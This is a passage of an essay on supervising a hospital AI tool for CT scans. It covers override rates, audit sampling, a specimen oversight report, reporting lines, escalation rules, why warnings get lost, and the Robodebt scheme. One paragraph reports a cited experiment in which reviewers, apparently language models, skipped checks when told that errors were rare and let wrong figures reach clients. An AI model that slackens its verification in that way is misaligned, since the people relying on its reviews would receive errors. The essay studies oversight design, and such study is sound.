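A very high override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians sometimes override more than 90% of alerts (not of all outputs). Most of those alerts may have been useless, or the clinicians may have dismissed alerts out of habit, including the few that mattered. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore reviews how often doctors override alerts separately from whether they are right to do so.

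The override rate still belongs in the report because a sudden jump from 5% to 12% is worth investigating, whatever the cause. But no one should set a target for it, since team B could hit any target by overriding at random.

### Finding the errors that nobody overrode

Unlike in the example, a real clinical lead would not already know which outputs are wrong and would see only 98 overrides for each team. If a second radiologist re-reads team A's 98 overridden scans, the lead will learn that 60 of the overrides were right. The 40 errors that team A missed are among the 1,902 outputs it accepted. A few will surface when a patient comes back ill, but the only dependable way to count them is to re-check accepted outputs too.

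Re-reading all 1,902 would take too long, so the hospital draws a random sample of 300. The second radiologist should not see the tool's output or the first reading, because either could lead her into the same mistake. She finds six errors, or 2%.

Another sample might have contained four errors or nine, so the report should give a range as well. The Wilson interval works well when errors are rare:

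(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.02, n is 300 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

The clinical lead may conclude that team A probably accepted about 38 wrong outputs that month, and plausibly anywhere from 17 to 82. The team caught another 60, so its estimated hit rate is 61%, with a range of roughly 42% to 77%. That is enough to reject any claim that the radiologists catch nearly everything.

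She can't conclude that things got worse, because a change from three errors last month to six this month could easily be chance in samples of this size. She also can't infer much from the 2% about the errors she fears most. If five of the six were false alarms by the tool and one was a missed bleed, the number of missed bleeds among all the accepted outputs could be anywhere from 1 to about 35. The hospital would need a larger sample, drawn only from scans that the tool had marked as clear, to narrow that range.

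It helps to check overrides and accepted outputs together. Suppose a sample of 300 accepted outputs from team B contains 12 errors, a rate of 4% with an interval of 2.3% to 6.9%. This interval overlaps with team A's, so the two samples alone don't clearly separate the teams. But re-reading the overrides has already shown that team B caught only 20 errors. Together with the sample, that puts its hit rate between about 13% and 31%, well below team A's range.

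A sample with no errors has limits too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, proposes collecting about 3/q clean audits in a row before ending review of a type of task, where q is the highest tolerable error rate. If the radiology governance committee would accept one wrong output in 200 among scans marked as clear, it needs around 600 clean re-checks before it can drop the second look. The paper's own 140 clean audits show only that the error rate is below 2.1%, and even that claim is too strong, because many of the audited documents drew on the same source material. Similarly, 600 scans from one scanner in one week would be weak evidence about the other scanners.

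Another approach is to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch. This takes much less work than finding rare natural errors, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends it. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. The hospital would also have to keep the planted cases out of real patients' records. Planted errors are useful for training and for checking whether radiologists are paying attention, but I would not let them replace the random sample.

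Overseers may well read the report and adjust their effort to the error rate it gives. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers (apparently language models) were told that 3% of drafts were defective when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who were told the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. People may react less sharply, but a report that gives the error rate as "2%" without a range could make the next month's checking worse.

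### What two existing frameworks leave out

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) offers a form for documenting how an organisation supervises an AI system. Its seven fields cover the method's name, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, the human involvement, the conditions under which it can work, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. The paper uses "control" for preventing failures before or during operation and "oversight" mostly for later review and governance, so a radiologist's real-time check could count as either.

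A completed form describes how supervision should work. It could stay accurate for a year while the tool got worse, and it has no place for the month's 98 overrides. It is more useful as a standing document that the activity report refers to. If, according to the form, the method works only when radiologists have time to check every scan, the report's workload field shows whether they did.

Manheim and Homewood also suggest a simple score, coverage × detection × remediation, for organisations that have no other way to measure supervision. They don't work through an example, but Team A can serve as one. Its 60% hit rate could mean that the radiologists check every scan and notice 60% of the errors, or that they check 80% of scans and notice 75% of the errors in those, assuming that errors are equally common in the scans they skip. If they correct everything they notice, the score is 0.6 either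 way. But the clinical lead should look at training or image quality in the first case and at staffing in the second, so the three numbers are more useful than their product. The score also ignores overrides of correct outputs, so a team that rejected everything would get a high score.

The paper lists "management reporting" under management review in its table of oversight methods, but doesn't say what the reports should contain. It notes that such reviews need reliable instruments and independent channels for reporting and escalation, and that slow detection, internal pressure and fears about liability can cause the reviews to fail. Its five-level maturity scale mostly rewards organisations for mapping risks and publishing their safeguards, which reveals little about what staff tell their managers.

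The template in Gaube and colleagues' preprint is closer to what a hospital needs. It has places for incident logs, escalation pathways, the overseers' authority, the ways that oversight technology can fail, and the overseers' reasons for their decisions. The researchers tried it on four cases. Filling it in for the hiring case showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

However, it is also a description of a design. It lists signals to review weekly or monthly for the CT tool, but contains no form for reporting the findings. It also provides no place to record requests that management refused or the decision that a superior now has to make.

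Including the reason an overseer missed a problem would improve almost any activity report. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, successful monitoring depends on whether the right information was available, whether the overseer noticed it, and whether she interpreted it correctly. A radiologist may miss a bleed because the scan was blurred, because she was rushing, or because she mistook it for a harmless calcification. Recording which of these happened gives the clinical lead a much better idea of what to fix.

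### How short, and how much in words?

A manager responsible for thirty systems will not read twelve pages about one of them, but a summary can hide the uncertainty that matters most. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, found that every hospital with a summary table of indicators used traffic-light colours for the results. Many interviewees worried about red and orange flags triggered by unrealistic targets. One described senior staff and the board being alarmed by a change that was only random variation.

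A control chart helps with this by plotting a measure over time, with lines that mark how far chance alone would normally move it. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (2017) found that English hospital boards rarely saw charts like this. According to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, only 72 of the 589 charts in 30 hospitals' board papers were control charts, and 14 of the hospitals used none. The health service has since trained staff to make control charts, in sessions that take less than a day and a half, and use of the charts has grown. The editorial *Show me the data* (2022) also recommends charts with monthly points over a longer period.

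There is weak evidence that a report's format matters. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, includes a 2009 survey of 490 US hospitals. Hospitals whose boards used a dashboard with national benchmarks had better care and lower mortality. Reporting corrective actions to the board after patients came to harm showed no significant link with either. Well-run hospitals may be more likely to use such dashboards, so the survey can't show that a dashboard improves care.

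A sensible compromise is to give the superior one page and put the charts, case descriptions and audit method in an appendix, which she can open if something looks wrong. The page should give the range next to any estimate, which adds about four words.

The choice between fixed measures and free text is harder. Fixed categories let a hospital compare October with September, but they can only record problems someone anticipated. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases and picked reasons such as "will review chart" from a menu. None of the specific options let them say that the alert was wrong. They said so in some of the 98 comments they typed, where they also complained that the alert disrupted their work.

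Comments can expose faults that don't show up in the numbers. Researchers at a US hospital group found five broken alerts by chance when a student read the reasons doctors had typed for overriding them (Healthcare IT News, *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*). Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then reviewed the comments on every alert rule that had at least ten. The comments revealed malfunctions in 26% of all active rules, and *Cranky comments* gives this figure as a minimum. Even searching the comments for irritated words was an effective way to find broken alerts.

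*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff in two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single repeated letter. Making comments compulsory would probably have produced many more meaningless ones.

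I think the best arrangement is a short menu that includes "the tool is wrong" and "the tool got in the way", plus an optional comment box. Someone has to read every comment, and the report should quote one or two that make points the numbers can't convey. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, since a high correction rate doesn't prove that oversight is good. The quotes should not name the overseer unless the organisation has already settled when managers may see individual decisions.

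### A specimen report

The example below is for team A and uses the invented figures from this section and some new ones. The decisions come first in case the clinical lead reads no further.

**CT haemorrhage tool: activity report for October (invented example)**

From: clinical safety officer. To: clinical lead.

| Field | Report |
|---|---|
| Decisions now needed | 1. Governance committee, by 12 November: stop using the tool for patients with recent head surgery? We recommend yes. 2. Clinical lead, by 5 November: pay for a second reader at night until the end of the year? We recommend yes. Until then, night scans that the tool marks as clear will often get only a glance. |
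| Cases handled and share reviewed | The tool processed 2,000 scans. Radiologists fully checked 1,600 (80%). The other 400 were night scans that the tool had marked as clear. |
| Alerts | The tool moved 260 scans up the queue, compared with 190 to 225 in each of the previous six months. The rise began after the software update on 9 October. |
| Overrides | 98 (4.9%). Reasons: recent surgery 41, calcification 19, missed bleed 15, patient movement 12, not recorded 11. |
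| Halts and escalations | A radiologist phoned the clinical lead at 2 a.m. on 14 October after the tool missed three bleeds in a row on scanner 2. The lead suspended the tool on that scanner, and it is still off. The digital health team told the vendor the same day. |
| Results of later checks | A second radiologist re-read all 98 overrides and agreed with 60. She also re-read 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and found 6 errors (2%, likely range 0.9% to 4.3%). Five were false alarms by the tool and one was a small missed bleed. We recalled that patient, who had come to no harm. Estimated hit rate: 61% (likely range 42% to 77%). |
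| Near misses | The three bleeds on scanner 2. The radiologist caught all of them, and one patient had surgery that night. |
| Workload and time per case | Median review time was four minutes by day and under two at night. The night team was one radiologist short on 11 of 31 nights. |
| Faults in the oversight tools | The override form did not save reasons from 9 to 11 October, which explains the 11 missing ones. |
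| Requests refused or unanswered | Extra night radiologist: requested 3 September, refused 20 September because of cost. List of changes in the software update: requested from the vendor 15 October, no reply. |
| In a radiologist's words | "It flags nearly everyone who's just had surgery. I've started to tune it out for those patients, and one of them will have a real bleed." |

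## Who should receive reports, and how fast?

The specimen report goes to the clinical lead. Suppose she is also the manager who turned down the extra night radiologist in September. She understands the report better than almost anyone, but part of it is about her own decision. The report could go to someone with less at stake instead, but such people tend to know less about head scans and take longer to act.

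### Three possible recipients

An organisation can send reports to the manager who runs the AI-supported operation, to an independent risk or compliance function, or to a committee of the board. In the hospital, these are the clinical lead, a risk office that answers to the chief executive, and a quality committee that meets every three months. (The risk office and the committee are further additions to the preprint's case.)

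| | Clinical lead | Risk office | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work | High: she reads scans and knows the staff | Moderate: it knows the rules and the hospital's other AI tools, but may have nobody who can read a scan | Low: it depends on summaries |
| Conflict of interest | Strong: she answers for costs and waiting times, and may have caused the problem | Weaker, provided she has no say over its budget or appraisals | Weaker, though members may want to protect the hospital's reputation |
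| Speed | Minutes | Hours or days, and rarely at night | Weeks or months, unless the chair calls a special meeting |
| Power to provide resources | Can change rotas and spend her own budget | Has little money but can object and ask | Can press the chief executive to pay |

The clinical lead's conflict of interest matters less in an emergency than with a slow problem. If the tool misses three bleeds in a row, she has a strong reason to act, because if she ignores the call, a patient could soon die and she could lose her job. With a slow problem, such as a short-staffed night shift, she can put off a decision for months, and nobody will be able to point to a single night that proves her wrong.

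The risk office is better at spotting those slow problems, especially when several departments have the same complaint. But it can't move a radiologist to the night shift, and nobody there will answer the phone at 2 a.m. The board committee has the most influence over money, though it might not discuss October's faults until January.

### The three lines model

Many organisations sort these roles using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published in its current form in 2020. (The details of the model and of dual reporting given here are unconfirmed.) The first line is the staff and managers who provide a service and manage its risks. The second line is specialists in risk or compliance who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check the other two lines and answer to the board.

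In the hospital, the radiologists and the clinical lead are the first line, and the risk office is the second. The clinical safety officer is harder to place. Her job sounds like second-line work, but if the clinical lead writes her appraisal and sets her budget, she will find it hard to challenge the clinical lead. The model allows organisations to blend the first two lines, so a hospital could follow it fully and still leave her in this position. Asking who can promote or dismiss her is more informative than asking which line she belongs to.

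Internal auditors don't need the monthly report. Once a year they could compare a few reports with the system log and check whether anyone answered the escalations.

A head of internal audit often reports to both the chief executive and a board committee. The chief executive handles everyday matters such as leave and expenses, while the committee approves the audit plan and budget and decides whether to appoint or dismiss the head of audit. The hospital could do something similar for the safety officer. The clinical lead would arrange her working week, and the head of the risk office would approve what she checks and write her appraisal.

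Under dual reporting, the two bosses can give contradictory instructions, or each can assume that the other has read the report. The hospital should write down which boss must respond, and the other can check that the response arrives. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar role for a compliance officer, who monitors the communication between frontline operators and developers.

### Data protection officers

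The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a large test of whether a formal reporting line to top management works. It requires public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation on the law and checks whether it complies. Under Article 38(3), the officer must "directly report to the highest management level".

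The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates Europe's data-protection authorities. For its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024), 25 authorities, most of them using a shared questionnaire, examined the position of data protection officers. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed answers, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers.

Respondents most often said that officers reported to top management once or twice a year; the median share giving this answer across the participating countries was 45.64%. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said that the organisation did not expect the officer to report to top management. Three authorities found officers who were expected to report to lower levels of management. In some cases the organisational chart connected the officer to top management only by a dotted line, which usually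 indicates a weaker relationship.

Each authority behind these figures chose its own sample, and the number of answers ranged from 10 to 10,257. The median gives every country equal weight, so it isn't the share of all 17,490 respondents. The EDPB notes that organisations may have described their own compliance more favourably than their officers would have, so actual compliance could be worse.

The survey found other weaknesses that a reporting line doesn't fix:

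- A median of only 45.82% of officers worked full time in the role, and some authorities were concerned that organisations had no deputy.
- In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said that the officer belonged to top management. Such an officer has excellent access but may end up judging his or her own decisions.
- One authority warned that officers who don't control their own budget may avoid criticising the organisation for fear of cuts.
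- Between 0% and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that an officer had suffered dismissal or another penalty for doing the job. Most of these answers came from the employers.

The survey measured access and working conditions, so it can't show whether organisations with better access broke the law less often. It does show that people can have a legal right to reach top management and still have very little contact with it. A hospital that adopts the same rule for its safety officer should also set how often she reports, give her a deputy and protect her budget. Even then, one or two meetings a year would be far too few for a tool whose performance can change after a software update.

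### The Columbia precedent

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

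The managers responsible for the shuttle programme's cost and schedule also controlled its safety requirements and could waive them. Safety staff depended largely on the programme for funding, so the programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy. One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. During the flight, engineers exchanged worried e-mails about the foam, but the e-mails never reached the team managing the mission.

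The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." A separate recommendation gave the headquarters safety office direct authority over the programme's safety staff, with its own funding.

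NASA had already tried a weaker version of this. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office whose head would report directly to the NASA administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but its head never received that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA had not introduced it by the time of the Columbia accident. The head of the safety office had by then reported to the administrator for more than sixteen years, which is good evidence that reporting directly to the top isn't enough by itself.

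NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts, who were paid from a central fund and had as much say as programme managers on questions of human safety. After about a year, a new administrator moved the authority into the existing engineering departments. Engineers there reported through the heads of NASA's centres, so they were still outside the programme managers' chain of command.

Opinions on the wider reform differed. The task group that checked NASA's preparations for flying again judged that the agency had met the intent of the management recommendations, according to a status report on SpaceRef. But seven of the group's members blamed poor leadership for continuing cultural problems, as reported by Harwood (2005) in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*. Two years later, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) was more positive,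 describing mission meetings as open and vigorous and saying that participants welcomed dissent.

In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator, to whom the heads of the centres report, now also serves as chief engineer (NASA, 2026). The directorates that run missions report to the administrator instead. NASA says this arrangement protects autonomy in engineering decisions. It keeps the chief engineer out of the missions' direct chain of command but gives him a large general management job. It is unconfirmed whether technical decisions have become more or less independent.

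The Columbia accident is convincing evidence against letting one manager control both the schedule and the safety staff's funding. The evidence for NASA's remedy is much weaker, because NASA changed several things at once and altered the technical authority before it had much of a track record.

### Do independent staff lose touch?

The usual objection to independence is that people outside an operation gradually stop understanding it. They no longer hear that a particular scanner has been behaving oddly, and they may ask for checks that are out of date. A clinical lead who receives such requests will learn to ignore them, and will sometimes be right to do so.

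NASA's experience partly supports the objection. In the 1990s the agency handed much of its safety work to a contractor and lost so much expertise that it came to rely on the contractor to find problems. But keeping checkers close to the work also has risks. At the Kennedy Space Center, quality inspectors worked inside the division that prepared the shuttles, and the investigators worried that they would become too familiar with the work to judge it well.

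Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, deals with this by rotating key headquarters staff into field posts. It keeps authority over safety requirements separate from programme management, and its leaders ask for minority opinions and bad news. At the time of the investigation, it had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The investigators also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for US Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

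Both comparisons are weak evidence at best. Commercial launches differ from military ones in many ways besides the independent check. The investigators picked organisations that were already known for safety, and nobody counted the independent bodies that failed.

Still, rotation is easy enough to copy. The safety officer could spend a day every fortnight in the radiologists' reading room while the risk office continues to approve her plans. The clinical lead should also be able to attach a written comment to the monthly report, so that she can correct a misunderstanding without rewriting it.

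It is probably best to send the same regular report to the clinical lead and the risk office at the same time. The clinical lead must respond, and the risk office checks that she does. The board committee needs only a page every quarter, with the main trends, the requests that management refused and any disagreement between the other two recipients. This schedule is too slow for a tool that starts to fail between reports.

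### The cost of waiting for the next report

Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 5% to 15% just after a monthly report goes out (these figures are also invented). At 2,000 outputs a month, it will produce about 300 wrong outputs before the next report instead of 100. If radiologists still catch 60% of errors, they will accept about 80 of the extra 200.

The general formula is:

Extra wrong outputs = outputs per day × rise in error rate × days until someone acts

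In a 30-day month, the tool produces about 67 outputs a day, so each day of delay adds 6.7 wrong ones. A fault is as likely to start late in the month as early, so on average about 100 wrong outputs would build up before the next report. A weekly report would cut the worst case from 200 to 47. If the hospital relied on the quarterly page to its board committee, the worst case would be 600.

The delay continues after the report arrives, until someone acts on it. In the October specimen, oversight staff ask the governance committee to decide by 12 November. If the fault began on 1 October and nobody acted until that deadline, it would run for 42 days and produce about 280 extra wrong outputs. More frequent reports would therefore help only if the committee could also decide sooner.

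Regular reports suit trends, staffing and money, but an escalation should go first to whoever can stop the tool soonest. That is usually the clinical lead, even though the lead has a conflict of interest. Sending the risk office a copy at the same time makes the escalation harder for the lead to ignore.

### Thresholds that flood or starve management

The hospital has to decide when an overseer should phone a manager. Managers who get too many warnings will stop paying attention to them, as many doctors do with drug alerts, but if the threshold for calling is too high, managers may hear nothing until a patient has been harmed.

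NASA's shuttle programme listed more critical hazards than any manager could keep in mind, yet its main problem database didn't show how often foam was hitting the shuttle. The list contained 5,396 hazards, including 4,222 where a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The programme had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Staff entered a foam strike in the database only if someone had formally declared it an anomaly.

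A simple threshold for the CT tool is a set number of overrides in a day. Team A's radiologists normally override about three outputs a day. If the tool's error rate rose to 15% and they still caught 60% of errors, they would override about seven a day. The table compares three thresholds using these invented figures.

| Escalate when daily overrides reach | False triggers while the tool works normally | Average wait after the error rate rises | Extra wrong outputs during the wait |
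|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 7 a month | 1.2 days | 8 |
| 8 | One every 7 or 8 weeks | 2.4 days | 16 |
| 12 | One every 18 years | 17 days | 112 |

A threshold of five would trigger seven needless calls to the clinical lead each month. A threshold of 12 would trigger almost none, but the fault would typically run for more than two weeks before she was called. Eight is a reasonable compromise. The calculation assumes overrides occur independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson distribution). Real overrides cluster on busy days and faulty scanners, so there would be more false triggers than the table shows. The hospital should test any threshold on several months of its own logs before adopting it.

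Even a well-chosen threshold depends on how many errors staff catch. Team B catches only 20% of errors, so its overrides would rise from about three a day to just over four, and a threshold of eight would take about two weeks to trigger. The hospital therefore needs some triggers that don't depend on the override count, such as a single serious miss or a sharp change in the tool's own alerts.

The clinical lead shouldn't set the thresholds alone, because she could quietly choose ones that never inconvenience her. NASA's investigators had a similar concern when they proposed that the independent authority decide what counts as an anomaly. The hospital's governance committee could set the thresholds on the safety officer's advice and review them every six months.

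### An escalation rule in full

The rule below is a proposal for the hospital's CT tool. Its times and numbers are invented, and no study has tested the whole rule.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any one of these: the tool misses two bleeds on the same scanner in one shift; radiologists override eight outputs in a day; the stop procedure fails; or a radiologist has reason to think that the next patient is at risk |
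| Recipient | The clinical lead, by phone, with a short written note to the risk office at the same time |
| Deputy | A named senior radiologist on the on-call rota, with the same power to suspend the tool |
| Time to acknowledge | Ten minutes for the clinical lead, then ten for the deputy. Only a spoken reply counts |
| Written decision | Within an hour of the reply: continue, restrict or suspend, with the reason, the decision-maker's name and a time for review |
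| Feedback to the overseer | A copy of the decision at once, and the result of any investigation within seven days |
| If nobody answers | After 20 minutes, the radiologist suspends the tool on the affected scanner. It stays off until the clinical lead or deputy makes a written decision. The risk office finds out the next working day why nobody answered |

Staff need a reason to use the last trigger, but they don't need proof. When Columbia's engineers wanted pictures of the damaged wing, shuttle managers refused, and the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. A radiologist who gets bad results from a scanner at 2 a.m. can't establish the cause, and she shouldn't have to before reporting the problem.

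The time allowed for acknowledging a report should depend on how much the system can do in the meantime. The CT tool processes about three scans an hour, so a 20-minute wait while two managers don't answer affects roughly one patient. A welfare system that makes 10,000 decisions an hour (another invented figure) would make more than 3,300 in that time, so it would need an automatic pause or a delay before its decisions take effect.

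The hospital requires a written decision even if the clinical lead chooses to keep the tool running. Otherwise, the lead could put off the review until morning, and the tool would keep running without anyone having to justify it. The decision should also note whether the hospital must inform the vendor or the regulator, because the law sets its own deadlines for that.

Feedback is easy to leave out of such a rule because it comes after the emergency, but a two-line message would be enough. Without one, a radiologist can't tell whether the clinical lead investigated her warning and found it mistaken or forgot about it, and she can't learn to judge the next case better.

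Suspending the tool when nobody answers is reasonable here because radiologists can read head scans without it. Staff would then need another way to put urgent patients first. For a system that people can't safely replace at short notice, such as one that controls moving equipment, the default should be to switch to a slower or more restricted mode.

The hospital has to grant radiologists this emergency power in advance and make sure the night team knows how to use it. The risk office could test the rule twice a year by calling the on-call numbers at night and timing the replies. The next monthly report should include those times and every real escalation that went unanswered.

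## Why do warnings fail to reach the top?

The escalation rule depends on radiologists phoning when they see a problem, and on the person who answers wanting to hear about it. Either can fail to happen. A warning can also be worded so mildly that nobody acts on it. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Most people dislike giving bad news, even when they didn't cause it and the listener has no power over them. Psychologists call this the "mum effect", after experiments that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970. In the basic design, a participant took a telephone message for a stranger who was due to join the same study. The stranger had to ring home, either for good news or for bad news. Participants passed on the good news more readily and more fully. (The details of this design are unconfirmed.)

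People seem more reluctant to pass on bad news to someone who outranks them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which employees played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Employees who wanted promotion or distrusted their boss seemed to do this most, although the evidence is inconsistent.

The easiest remedy is to make reporting bad news routine. If the monthly report has a field for near misses, a safety officer can report them in her usual paperwork instead of starting an awkward conversation. That won't help much if she expects to suffer for what she writes.

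### Fear and futility

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. About a third of the 40 had kept quiet about problems with how their organisation worked, which would include a faulty CT tool.

They gave several reasons, and many gave more than one:

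- 30% feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer"
- 27.5% feared damaging a working relationship
- 25% thought that speaking up would change nothing
- 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion
- 20% worried about harming someone else.

A ban on retaliation solves only part of the problem. A hospital can forbid the clinical lead from firing a radiologist who complains, but it can't stop colleagues from thinking of her as difficult. It can do more about the belief that reporting is pointless, which is why the escalation rule requires a written decision and a reply to the overseer.

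Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt unable to raise it. Morrison and Milliken had proposed in 2000 that employees learn from one another that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. A new radiologist who hears how management refused the extra night post may therefore never take a concern to the clinical lead, who might have listened.

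The interviews can't show how many warnings never reach management. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and the 85% includes anyone who had stayed silent even once. Nobody counted the concerns that the same people did raise.

Later work supports part of the explanation. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, that link silence to feeling powerless. The link was much weaker when employees saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan suggests that speaking up and staying silent are largely separate behaviours, although this is unconfirmed. If they are separate, a manager who receives plenty of suggestions can't assume she is also hearing the worst news.

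### Summaries that remove doubt

A warning can disappear without anyone trying to hide it. The October report includes a 2% error rate among accepted outputs (likely range 0.9% to 4.3%) and 400 night scans that nobody fully checked. The clinical lead might shorten this to "an error rate of about 2%, with some pressure at night", and the chief executive might then tell the board that the tool is 98% accurate. Each version would be a fair or nearly fair summary of the one before, but the board wouldn't learn about the 400 scans.

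Something similar happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme. A new minister took charge of the department running it in December 2017, and his briefing cited a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The report did not say what the briefing claimed it did, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the Royal Commission into the scheme.

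Warnings would lose less on the way up if every level received the most important sentence and its range unchanged, and if the safety officer saw the board's version before the board did. She is the person most likely to notice what is missing.

### Superiors who would rather not know

Some superiors avoid information that would oblige them to act. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants chose between two payments without knowing whether the one that paid them more would hurt another player. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but a little under half didn't. These details are unconfirmed. A manager can do the same thing less visibly by asking for spoken briefings or leaving an awkward document in draft.

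The law can encourage superiors to avoid bad news, since honest ignorance is usually a good defence for a Delaware officer. It is hard to tell from outside whether a superior is avoiding bad news or is too busy to read it. Requiring a written reply to every serious warning works in both cases, because the reply records that the warning arrived.

### A simple model

Suppose that a warning about the CT tool reaches the board only if the radiologist, the safety officer, the clinical lead and the chief executive each pass it on. If each does so with probability 0.8 (an invented figure), the warning arrives with probability

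0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

So four fairly conscientious people lose more than half of all warnings between them. Now add a second channel, such as a direct line to the risk office and from there to the board, which works with probability 0.3. The warning fails only if both routes fail:

1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.59

Even a rather poor second channel therefore helps a lot. The table compares it with other changes.

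| Change | Chance that the warning arrives |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Three radiologists report the problem instead of one | 0.51 |
| The hospital removes one level | 0.51 |
| It adds the second channel | 0.59 |
| Each level passes on 90% of warnings instead of 80% | 0.66 |

Extra witnesses are of limited help because their warnings all pass through the same three people above them. The second channel bypasses those people.

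These figures assume that failures are independent, but real failures tend to have common causes. If the chief executive has promised the board savings from the CT tool, everyone below her knows it, and the same warning is unwelcome at every level.

Suppose that six warnings in ten threaten nobody's interests, and everyone passes them on. The other four threaten a budget or a deadline, and each of four levels of management passes those on with probability 0.5. Given a random selection of warnings, each level would still pass on 80%. About 63% of all warnings reach the board, compared with 41% if every warning had the same 80% chance at each level. But only one in 16 of the unwelcome warnings, which the board most needs, gets through.

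Common causes also weaken the second channel. If it is independent and works 30% of the time for any warning, it raises the chance that an unwelcome warning reaches the top from 6% to 34%. If the same pressures affect it, so that it works for only 7.5% of unwelcome warnings, the chance rises only to 13%. A hotline run by the clinical lead's deputy would probably be closer to the second case.

### Robodebt: how the scheme worked

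Robodebt used no machine learning; its software produced debts by applying a formula that people had written. The scheme is relevant to AI because staff found serious faults in an automated system and their superiors kept it running for years.

According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the income people declared while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often a whole year. The software then raised a debt wherever the average exceeded the income allowed for a fortnight.

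In an invented example, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The software averages her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, so it counts $500 of income in each fortnight when she earned nothing. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three tax years, with as little human involvement as possible. It began with pilots and a manual version in 2015 and moved fully online in September 2016.

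### Where the warnings stopped

DHS ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. In late 2014 DSS's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A former DSS director later called the advice "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported. A DHS analysis that year also found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff had worked out by hand.

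DSS sent its objections to DHS in January 2015. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of the proposal, forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". A new draft of the minister's briefing then left out averaging and the need to change the law. After DSS protested again, the final version mentioned a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed it in February.

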